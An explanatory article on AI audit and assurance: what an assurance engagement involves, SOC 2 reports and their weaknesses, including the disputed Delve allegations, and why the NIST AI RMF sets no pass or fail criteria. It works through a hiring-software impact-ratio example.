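# AI Audit Standards: IEEE 7003, the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Prospects for a SOC 2-Style Assurance Regime

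## What an AI audit consists of

In an AI audit, an independent party assesses an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated benchmarks and reports a conclusion. Customers, regulators and the public can rarely inspect such systems themselves, so they depend on others to do it. The method comes largely from accountants, who developed it for company accounts and have since applied it to other things that outsiders cannot easily check, such as carbon emissions and information security.

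People use the term "AI audit" for several different kinds of work, according to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, and its Canadian counterpart. Some of the consultancies and internal teams that offer them may not follow the professional standards that bind accountants, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI", since an "AI audit" could also be an ordinary financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. But many jurisdictions regulate the word "assurance", so she and her colleagues call their product an "evaluation report".

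Hiring software makes a convenient example. Suppose a vendor sells a system that screens résumés and decides which applicants go forward to a recruiter. Of 1,000 applicants from one group the system advances 400; of 1,000 from another it advances 280. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. Dividing a group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

An employer considering buying the software would want to know whether that figure is right, whether the vendor has noticed it, and whether anyone at the vendor is responsible for acting on it. An audit may answer one of these questions without addressing the others.

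### The parts of an audit

Accountants call the product of such work assurance, meaning an independent conclusion, based on evidence, that raises other people's confidence in a claim. The main international rules for assurance on anything other than past financial results are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the vendor, answers for whatever the auditor examines. The auditor must be independent of the vendor. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report, here the employers who buy the software. Rejected applicants arguably have more at stake than anyone, but they count as intended users only if the auditor expects them to use the report.

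The vendor often hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor. This is why the ethics code behind ISAE 3000 covers independence in such detail. The threats it lists include the size of a client's fees, long association between senior staff and the client, and other services the auditor sells to the same client. For example, a firm that had designed the vendor's bias tests would be badly placed to judge them.

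The subject matter is whatever the auditor examines, such as the screening results from January to June. The criteria are the benchmarks the auditor measures it against, which here include the formula for the impact ratio. The vendor usually makes a written claim, called the management assertion, such as "our impact ratio for the period was 0.70". The auditor gathers evidence for and against this claim from application logs, the code that computes the ratio and interviews with staff. The IAASB asks for evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and concedes that it will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive". The auditor then states a conclusion in a written report.

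The conclusion concerns the match between a claim and the criteria, so a vendor that accurately states a ratio of 0.70 can receive a clean opinion, while one that claimed at least 0.80 on the same data should receive an adverse opinion. A clean opinion therefore reflects well on the software only if the claim itself does.

### Kinds of engagement

A vendor that wants to tell customers about its impact ratio has several options, some much more reliable for customers than others. The cheapest is self-assessment, in which the vendor's own staff calculate the ratio and publish it. They may do this well, but no independent party has checked their work. The vendor might instead hire a consultant to find the cause of the gap and recommend changes. This could help applicants more than any audit, but the consultant works for the client and has no duty to give outsiders a conclusion, so the IAASB excludes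 consulting from assurance.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out steps agreed with the client in advance and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, the accountant might recompute the ratio from the March application log and record the result. Readers get a reliable answer to a narrow question, but they have to judge for themselves whether it was the right one to ask.

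In an attestation, in the usual sense, an accountant goes further and reports a conclusion on the subject matter or on management's claim about it. SOC 2, the report that software buyers commonly request on a supplier's security, is an attestation. US standards also count agreed-upon procedures as a type of attestation, alongside two types that do end in a conclusion, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). A US report labelled an attestation may therefore not contain an opinion. IAASB does not count agreed-upon procedures as assurance. Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In what IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the vendor computes the ratio and the auditor checks it, while in a "direct" engagement the auditor computes it.

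A certification body issues a certificate formally stating that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Another body may accredit the certifier, which means finding it competent and impartial.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of confidence, called reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level", then gives a positive opinion that the ratio was, in all material respects, what the vendor claims. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. US accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

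An examination takes much more work than a review. To examine the vendor's figure of 0.70, an auditor might test whether the log captures every applicant, trace a sample of applicants back to their original files and recalculate the ratio. In a review, the auditor would mostly question staff and look for oddities, such as a month in which the ratio jumps. AICPA staff explain in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) that questions alone are not enough even for a review. Under the wording they describe, though, a reviewer would have no duty to obtain evidence that the underlying information is accurate and complete. That is a serious gap for an impact ratio, which may be worthless if the log is incomplete. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published the proposal in February 2026, and if adopted it would apply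 to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

IAASB does not accept insufficient evidence as a reason for a vendor to switch from reasonable assurance to the lower level, limited assurance. Switching would not solve a problem with the criteria either, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other, according to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

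### Suitable criteria

"Suitable" is a technical term in both the US and the international standards. Without a fixed benchmark, two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence and have no way to settle the disagreement, so an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable should normally decline the engagement. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The AICPA's traditional list, which the Journal of Accountancy explained in 2001, has four: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. The table applies the IAASB list to two claims the vendor might make.

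| Characteristic | What it means | "The system is ethical" | "The impact ratio was at least 0.80 on this population in this period" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users decide | Gives an employer nothing definite to act on | Bears on a risk that employers care about |
| Completeness | No omission of factors likely to affect users' decisions | Nobody can list the factors | Adequate for a claim about selection rates, inadequate for fairness in general |
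| Reliability (AICPA: measurability) | Different auditors reach reasonably consistent results | Depends on the auditor's moral views | The same log and definitions give the same number |
| Neutrality (AICPA: objectivity) | The result is free from bias | The vendor can choose a flattering meaning | Holds if nobody chose the population or period to flatter the result |
| Understandability | Users can follow it | Each reader supplies a different meaning | Needs a short definition of the ratio |

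ICAEW offers a test for vague laws and regulations that works just as well on vague claims. The test is whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared". The claim "ethical" fails because one vendor might use it to mean that it tells applicants about the software, and another to mean that it keeps selection rates close together.

An auditor can test the claim about the ratio only if its terms are defined. Suppose that 150 of the second group's 1,000 applicants had submitted incomplete forms, and nobody in the first group had. If the vendor excludes those 150, the second group's selection rate becomes 280 out of 850, or about 33%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82. That puts the vendor above 0.80, although neither the software nor its treatment of any applicant has changed. The criteria therefore have to specify who counts as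 an applicant, what counts as advancing, which groups to compare, and what dates to cover. Intended users must also be able to see the criteria, or they cannot know what the ratio means.

If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB lets the auditor report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. For example, an audit of a system's impact ratio does not establish that the system is fair, because fairness might also include how accurately the system judges members of each group or how it treats disabled applicants.

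The IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them or a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process, provided they meet users' needs. The AICPA has a stronger rule, under which criteria from bodies designated by its Council are suitable by definition. The SOC 2 criteria, set out in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), have that status. For AI, the AICPA has named the lack of suitable criteria as an obstacle.

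A well-known standard may still be too general to audit against. ICAEW gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which it says an organisation should first convert into control objectives specific to itself. Similarly, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to AI frameworks but have to supplement them, because an AI that books holidays and one that performs heart surgery need very different levels of precision.

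### The four-fifths benchmark

The figure of 0.80 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group. The vendor's system falls below that threshold. It advanced 40% of the first group, so it would have had to advance 320 applicants from the second group, 40 more than it did.

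The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate further, and a ratio below it does not prove discrimination. The ratio ignores sample size. If a system advances 4 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.75, and one more successful applicant from the second group would bring it to 1. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the vendor's figures, which is more than five standard errors with 1,000 applicants in each group. But even when a gap is certainly real, the ratio does not show what caused it, and US law lets an employer defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A ratio above 0.80 does not clear a system either, because under the guidelines a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

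The benchmark's official standing is in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. If they are withdrawn, auditors could still use 0.80 as a criterion, but they would probably have to justify it instead of just citing the guidelines.

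### Three possible subjects

An auditor could examine the vendor's governance: whether it has a policy on bias, who is responsible for that policy, and whether managers review the risks. The auditor could instead examine the controls around the system, which are procedures or technical measures to prevent, detect or correct failures, such as a monthly bias test or a rule that nobody changes the model without approval. Or the auditor could examine the system's behaviour, of which the impact ratio is one measure.

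Audits of governance, controls and behaviour can reach different findings about the same system. Suppose the vendor has a sound policy and runs its bias test every month, but the test returns a ratio of about 0.70 each time and staff just file the result. An audit of governance might find the policy and the roles in order. An audit of controls might find that the test operated as described, if the description requires a test but no response to the result. Only an audit of behaviour would have to report the 0.70. Conversely, a system with no controls may show a good ratio this quarter, but nobody would notice if the next update ruined it.

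*EY & ACCA urge trustworthy AI with robust assessment frameworks* (Knowles, 2025) reports a different classification, in which EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants sort AI assessments into governance, conformity and performance. Conformity, which means compliance with laws, regulations and standards, fits awkwardly with the other two because it describes where the criteria come from, and a law can set criteria for governance, controls or behaviour. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that audits of functionality are more likely at companies that develop AI, while audits at companies that deploy it may focus more on governance. Hiring software fits that division badly, because the impact ratio depends on who applies, and the employer attracts the applicants.

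What an auditor examines depends heavily on the document that supplies the criteria. Four documents recur in claims about well-governed AI. The AICPA publishes the criteria and guidance for SOC 2, while independent accounting firms write the individual reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards organisations, jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, publishes IEEE 7003.

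## How a SOC 2 report is produced and what it proves

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report gives a supplier's customers an independent accountant's opinion on how the supplier handles and protects their data. These suppliers, which the AICPA calls service organisations, include cloud hosts, payroll processors and sellers of online software. The hiring-software vendor would be typical, since it stores thousands of résumés for employers.

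### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which dealt with companies that outsource work affecting their accounts, such as payroll. If a payroll processor had 500 customers, up to 500 auditors might have wanted to inspect it. Under SAS 70 one auditor examined the processor's controls, and the customers' auditors used that auditor's report.

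Data centres and software companies later began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of security. SAS 70 was poorly suited to this because it contained no security criteria and each company wrote the control objectives for its own audit. The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. SOC 1 reports serve SAS 70's original purpose of supporting financial audits. SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and auditors judge every company's controls against the same published criteria.

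### Scope, description and assertion

The vendor first decides what the engagement will cover. It might include its résumé-screening product and leave out a chatbot it sells to the same employers. It also chooses any combination of the five categories, as Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. If the product runs on another company's servers, the vendor can "carve out" that company's controls, and customers who want assurance about the servers need a separate report from the host.

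None of the five categories covers fairness. The closest is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. But the vendor's software could score every résumé exactly as its designers intended and still produce an impact ratio of 0.70.

Management then writes a description of the system, covering the services, the main commitments to customers, and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data involved. Management also has to disclose certain security incidents and list any controls that customers must operate themselves, such as telling the vendor when a recruiter leaves. The auditor judges the description against one set of AICPA criteria and the controls against another, according to a written statement published by the US Department of Labor (2022). In November 2026, the AICPA proposed changes to the description criteria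 (O'Bannon, 2026).

In the management assertion, the vendor claims that the description is accurate and that its controls are good enough to meet its commitments to customers under the chosen criteria. The controls are therefore judged partly against the vendor's own promises, so a vendor that has promised 99.9% availability needs stronger controls than one that has promised only reasonable efforts.

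### Criteria, controls and points of focus

The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee sets the Trust Services Criteria (AICPA, *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)*, 2023). Every SOC 2 engagement uses the common criteria, which are the only criteria in the security category. The current version has 33 common criteria, a total that the compliance reference site AuditDSS also gives.

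| Series | Subject | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment, including ethics and board oversight | 5 |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | 2 |
| CC5 | Control activities | 3 |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 |
| CC7 | System operations, including response to incidents | 5 |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 |
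| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 |
| | Total | 33 |

A vendor that adds availability takes on three more criteria, confidentiality adds two and processing integrity five. Privacy adds the most.

The 17 criteria in CC1 to CC5 come from a general internal control framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), and some are very broad. According to Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, CC1.1 requires that a company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". Auditors can assess this, though it sounds almost as vague as "the system is ethical", because they test the specific controls the company has matched to it, such as a code of conduct that every new employee signs. Another company might meet CC1.1 with different controls, so readers have to look at a company's controls to learn what it does.

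The vendor chooses those controls and maps each one to the criteria it helps meet, which may be several. Most criteria need more than one control. CC6.2, for example, covers granting and removing access to systems, and the vendor might meet part of it by requiring IT staff to disable a departing employee's accounts within one business day.

Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists points of focus, such as a periodic review of who has access. A company must meet the criterion but need not address every point of focus. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) calls them "a range of considerations". The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*).

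In practice the points of focus matter more than their optional status suggests. EY warned companies in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that they might have to change their controls and disclosures after the revision. An auditor who sees that a company has ignored a relevant point will presumably want to know how the company meets the criterion otherwise. The same would apply to the points of focus on AI in the AICPA's latest draft, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

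### Testing the controls

In a Type 1 report the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. A vendor that wrote its access policy last week could get a clean Type 1 report, so buyers usually prefer Type 2.

To test the design of a control, the auditor considers whether it would meet the criterion if staff followed it. A rule that IT staff disable accounts "when convenient" would fail even if they always followed it. To test the control's operation, the auditor questions staff, watches them work, inspects records or independently repeats a procedure. Questioning staff takes the least effort but is the least reliable method, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on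 it.

Suppose 200 employees left the vendor during the period. The auditor first compares the list of leavers with payroll records, because someone missing from the list could never enter the sample. The auditor then selects 25 leavers at random and checks when IT staff disabled their accounts. All 25 accounts were disabled on time.

If the true rate of late removals is *p*, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 25 is about (1 − *p*)^25. The 90% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 10%:

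(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.1

*p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/25) ≈ 0.088

The auditor can therefore be 90% confident that no more than about 8.8% of removals were late. This formula assumes a very large population, so the bound is slightly lower with only 200 leavers. But if 16 of the 200 removals had been late, the auditor would still have had an 11% chance of drawing a sample with no late removals.

This is good evidence that the process usually worked but poor evidence that nobody kept access, and one forgotten administrator account may be all an attacker needs. If 5% of removals in a large population were late, a sample of 25 would miss them all about 28% of the time. Lowering the upper bound on the late rate to 1% would take about 230 clean results, more than the number of people who left. Here the auditor would do better to check everyone, which software makes increasingly practical.

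The bound also depends on random selection, so it would mean little if the vendor had picked the 25 cases. It applies only to the rule as written. If the vendor had given itself 30 days to disable accounts, leaving a former employee's account active for four weeks would comply with the rule.

### Exceptions, the opinion and who may read it

If one of the 25 removals had been late, the upper bound would have risen to about 14.7%. The auditor would record the late removal as an exception, find out why it happened, and consider whether the vendor still met the criterion. The vendor might still have met it if, for example, a monthly access review had caught the account within days and nobody had used it in the meantime. A report can therefore include several exceptions and still give a clean opinion.

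If the exceptions are too serious for a clean opinion, the auditor modifies the opinion. A qualified opinion means a material problem affects only part of the subject matter, while an adverse opinion means the problem is material and pervasive. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may disclaim an opinion. Even a clean opinion does not certify that the company is free of breaches, as Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* points out.

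There is no SOC 2 certification, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 engagement offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and objects to badges because they imply that every company has done the same things. Two vendors with the same badge might have chosen different categories, systems and periods.

A reader therefore needs the report itself. In a Type 2 engagement, it includes the auditor's tests and their results. Auditors restrict it to specified parties who know enough about the system and the service to understand it, and vendors commonly ask for a confidentiality agreement first. An employer considering the hiring software could probably get a copy, but a rejected applicant could not. The vendor can commission a SOC 3 report for the public, which the accounting firm Sensiba describes in *Understanding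 SOC 3 Reports* as a summary of the Type 2 report. It leaves out the detailed tests and results that a sceptical reader would most want to see.

### Where the credibility comes from

SOC 2's influence comes largely from buyers. According to KPMG, organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. A vendor without a report may lose the sale or have to answer a long security questionnaire from each customer. Because one body owns the criteria, buyers in different industries can ask for the same kind of report.

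An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report without doing the work risks losing their licence and being sued. State laws reserve the work for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs), Pawlicki says, and those accountants must follow the AICPA's attestation standards. The Delaware Code, for instance, includes examinations under those standards in its definition of "attest" services. NASBA's *Enforcement Guide Second Edition* counts 55 state and territorial boards of accountancy, whose duties include holding accountants publicly accountable. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told *Journal of Accountancy* that accountants can also be liable for false claims that a third party makes on their behalf.

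According to the AICPA, accounting firms in its peer review programme must also have another firm review their accounting and auditing practice, including attestation engagements, every three years. New York once exempted firms with fewer than three CPAs from its own requirement, but legislators removed the exemption in 2017, according to the state's education department (NYSED, 2026). Outsiders can study some of the results, and *Who Audits the Auditors* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) used 24,041 peer review records to identify 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software, but a buyer can look up a particular firm in the same records.

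None of this establishes that companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches, which would be hard to study well. Vendors share the reports privately, so researchers cannot easily find out who has one, what it covers or which exceptions the auditor found. A simple comparison of breach rates could overstate the reports' effect, because companies that seek them may have had better security to begin with. It could also understate the effect, because those companies may hold more valuable data and detect more of the attacks against them.

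### Narrow scopes and weak controls

A vendor can get a clean report from which customers learn very little. The vendor might leave its riskiest product out of scope, or include only the security category when customers care most about availability. A buyer who only checks that a report exists will miss these omissions, which a careful reader can find in the system description.

Vague controls are harder to spot. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) warns that controls "written too broadly may be easy to pass" but give little assurance. If the hiring vendor's control were "management reviews access periodically", one hurried review a year would satisfy it. The auditor should object that the control is too weak for the criterion, but this is a matter of judgement, and the vendor pays the auditor.

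### "Fast and easy" reports

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that help vendors prepare for SOC 2. The tools can be useful, for example by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems so staff don't have to collect screenshots. But most of these companies are not accounting firms and cannot sign reports, so some have built networks of firms that can. Those firms are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Some software companies advertise compliance within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such providers are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

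O'Brien and the other critics in that article mostly work for established firms that lose business to cheaper competitors. The toolmakers reply that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A low price is not evidence of a bad audit, and examining a small company with a simple system should be quick.

The contracts between toolmakers and auditors give more reason for concern. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which sets out the ethics rules, describes arrangements in which a toolmaker sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee, or imposes a fixed deadline regardless of the risks. Some contracts make the auditor pay the toolmaker for access to evidence. An auditor who gets most clients through one toolmaker has a strong incentive to keep it happy, and a toolmaker that has promised its customers a "clean audit" will not want the auditor to report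 exceptions. If safeguards cannot deal with a serious threat to independence, the auditor must decline the work or withdraw.

The best-known allegations of fabrication concern Delve, an American startup that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer or group calling itself DeepDelver and claiming to be former customers accused Delve of producing fake compliance reports and using auditors that were fronts for foreign "certification mills", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Corporate Compliance Insights reports that DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 reports and claimed that 493 were nearly identical. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory.

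The allegations remain unproven, and Delve's founders deny them, calling them a coordinated smear campaign. The company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. It also says that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and it has offered customers free re-audits, according to TechInformed.

Small software companies that rent servers from the same host may well need the same controls and describe them in the same terms, so similar wording would not prove wrongdoing. Identical risk assessments would be more suspicious, and identical detailed test results from companies with different staff and different problems would be hard to explain innocently.

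Peer reviewers are now supposed to make comparisons of this kind. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted them that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A copied report may look sound until someone compares it with the original. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

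If the work falls materially short of professional standards, the peer reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming". The firm may then receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality management or submit finished work to an outside reviewer. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases a subject matter expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions.

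These measures should make mass-produced reports riskier for firms that take part in peer review, but reviews happen only every three years, so a firm could sign many reports before anyone compares them. Peer review also does not cover people who sign without a licence or without enrolling. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, which leaves the problem to state authorities. She also says most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the tools appropriately. That may be true, but she gives no figures, and the AICPA has an interest in SOC 2's reputation.

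### ISO/IEC 27001

Many suppliers, especially outside North America, rely on ISO/IEC 27001 instead of SOC 2, and some have both. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security risks. The 2022 edition also lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. A certification body, ideally an accredited one, audits the organisation and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between. The organisation can show the certificate to anyone, but a customer learns much less from it than from a Type 2 report because it doesn't list tests and exceptions. As in SOC 2, the organisation chooses the scope, so a certificate might cover only one office or product. Certification is also vulnerable to careless or dishonest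 auditors, and the accusations against Delve cover ISO/IEC 27001 as well as SOC 2, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

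## The NIST AI RMF, a risk framework without pass or fail

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a free, voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. A company that follows it gets neither an auditor's opinion, as in SOC 2, nor a certificate, as in ISO/IEC 27001. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce it, and NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page.

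NIST intended the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they build AI or only use it. The hiring-software vendor could use it, and so could a hospital or a bank. This breadth is largely why the framework is so general.

### Functions, outcomes and profiles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system for those risks, and under Manage it decides what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into categories, and those into a total of 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome.

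| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks (2.3) |
| Map | 5 | 18 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances (1.5) |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (2.11) |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | The organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed (1.1) |
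| Total | 19 | 72 | |

NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST wants organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify their choices, but it does not rank the characteristics, except to treat validity and reliability as necessary for the rest.

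An organisation can adapt the framework to its own situation by writing a profile. NIST gives "an AI RMF hiring profile" as an example. The vendor might write a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve, then plan how to close the gap. NIST doesn't prescribe a template for either.

The Playbook, an online companion, lists suggested actions for each subcategory and questions that an organisation can answer in its records. It is also voluntary.

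### From an outcome to evidence

Measure 2.11 is the subcategory most relevant to the vendor's impact ratio. It calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias, "as identified in the MAP function", and document the results.

The vendor would therefore start with Map, where it might record that the software affects applicants of different sexes, races and ages, and that the main harm would be the rejection of qualified people. If the vendor forgot about disabled applicants, a test of the listed risks would miss them too. Measure 3.1 partly addresses this by calling for regular work to identify unanticipated risks.

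The vendor then chooses a metric, such as the impact ratio, and runs the test. Its evidence for Measure 2.11 might include:

- a test plan that defines an applicant, the groups and the dates
- the application log and the code that computes the ratio
- results for each group, with sample sizes
- a review by someone who did not build the system
- minutes of the meeting at which managers discussed the results.

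In the Playbook's questions for Measure, NIST suggests that organisations also document how accurate and useful their metrics are and what corrective action they have taken.

Suppose the ratio comes out at 0.70. The vendor has evaluated bias and documented the result, so it has achieved the outcome in Measure 2.11. Its next step falls under Manage, where NIST's options for a high-priority risk include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The vendor could write down its reasons for accepting the gap and keep selling the software.

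That might still be illegal, and NIST expects organisations to understand and manage their legal obligations. It also says that development and deployment should stop if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when severe harms are occurring. But the vendor decides whether a ratio of 0.70 is unacceptable, unless a law or an industry rule already sets the limit.

### Why it is not an audit standard

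NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Even the subcategories that sound like tests depend on that tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, for example, a system's remaining safety risk should not exceed the risk tolerance, which the organisation usually sets. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations document how they arrived at their tolerance and review it regularly. This makes the choice visible but does not prevent an organisation from setting a lax tolerance.

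Organisations can also choose which subcategories to apply. NIST says the actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist", and expects some users to select from them according to their resources. A vendor that says it "uses the NIST AI RMF" might have worked through all 72 subcategories or only ten.

The framework also does not require an auditor. NIST issues no certificate for following it and accredits nobody to audit against it. The framework recommends independent review, but under Measure 1.3 the reviewers may be internal experts, provided they were not front-line developers of the system.

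SOC 2 is flexible in some of the same ways, but a company must meet every criterion in the categories it selects, and an accountant has to sign an opinion on whether it did, whereas a company using the NIST framework can skip a subcategory without telling anyone.

### What "audited against NIST" means

Consultancies and accounting firms can still sell audits based on the framework. The firm first agrees with the client which systems, subcategories and dates to cover. It then turns each outcome into criteria specific enough to test, since two auditors could look for different things under an outcome such as "fairness and bias are evaluated". Finally, it gathers evidence and reports whether the client met the criteria. The firm and client therefore make many of the important judgements before testing starts.

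Firms could write different criteria for Measure 2.11. One might require a monthly bias test with recorded results. The vendor would pass because its staff run the test every month and record the 0.70 result. Another firm might require an impact ratio of at least 0.80 among all applicants, and the vendor would fail.

A third firm might apply the same threshold to qualified applicants only. Suppose human reviewers judged 500 of the first group's 1,000 applicants to be qualified, and 350 of the second group's. If the software advanced 360 of the 500 and 252 of the 350, it advanced 72% of qualified applicants in each group:

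(252 ÷ 350) ÷ (360 ÷ 500) = 0.72 ÷ 0.72 = 1.00

The vendor would pass with a perfect ratio of 1.00. The overall figures are still 400 and 280, because the software also advanced 40 unqualified applicants from the first group and 28 from the second. This criterion is defensible, but it relies heavily on the reviewers' ratings. If they underrated the second group, the ratio would conceal the bias.

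Published interpretations of the framework already vary. The software company Airia asks in *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* whether bias tests used the populations the system affects, "not a generic benchmark". It also dismisses dashboards of metrics unrelated to the risks identified under Map, in favor of a metric that has changed a decision about whether to proceed. The vendor's monthly test would not meet that standard, though NIST's wording for Measure 2.11 does not require a test to change a decision. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, puts more weight on civil liberties and human experience.

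In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) matched all of the framework's 72 subcategories to his own set of AI controls. He concluded that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. He drafted the mapping with help from AI and reviewed it himself the next day, so another reviewer might well divide the 72 differently.

A buyer who receives an "audit against NIST" should ask which criteria the auditor used. The vendor has reason to prefer an audit firm whose criteria are easy to meet, and the framework contains no official criteria to compare them with.

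### The case for flexibility

No single set of thresholds would suit all AI. An impact ratio of 0.80 might be a sensible warning sign in hiring, but it would be little help in assessing software that looks for tumours, where missed cases matter far more. NIST therefore leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. In 2023 it also noted a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and official thresholds might have given weak measurements undue authority.

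Organisations can also game a threshold. The hiring vendor could reach 0.80 by advancing another 40 applicants from the second group at random, without making the software any better at assessing résumés. A company that won't be passed or failed may be more willing to look for embarrassing results and record them, although that depends on its managers.

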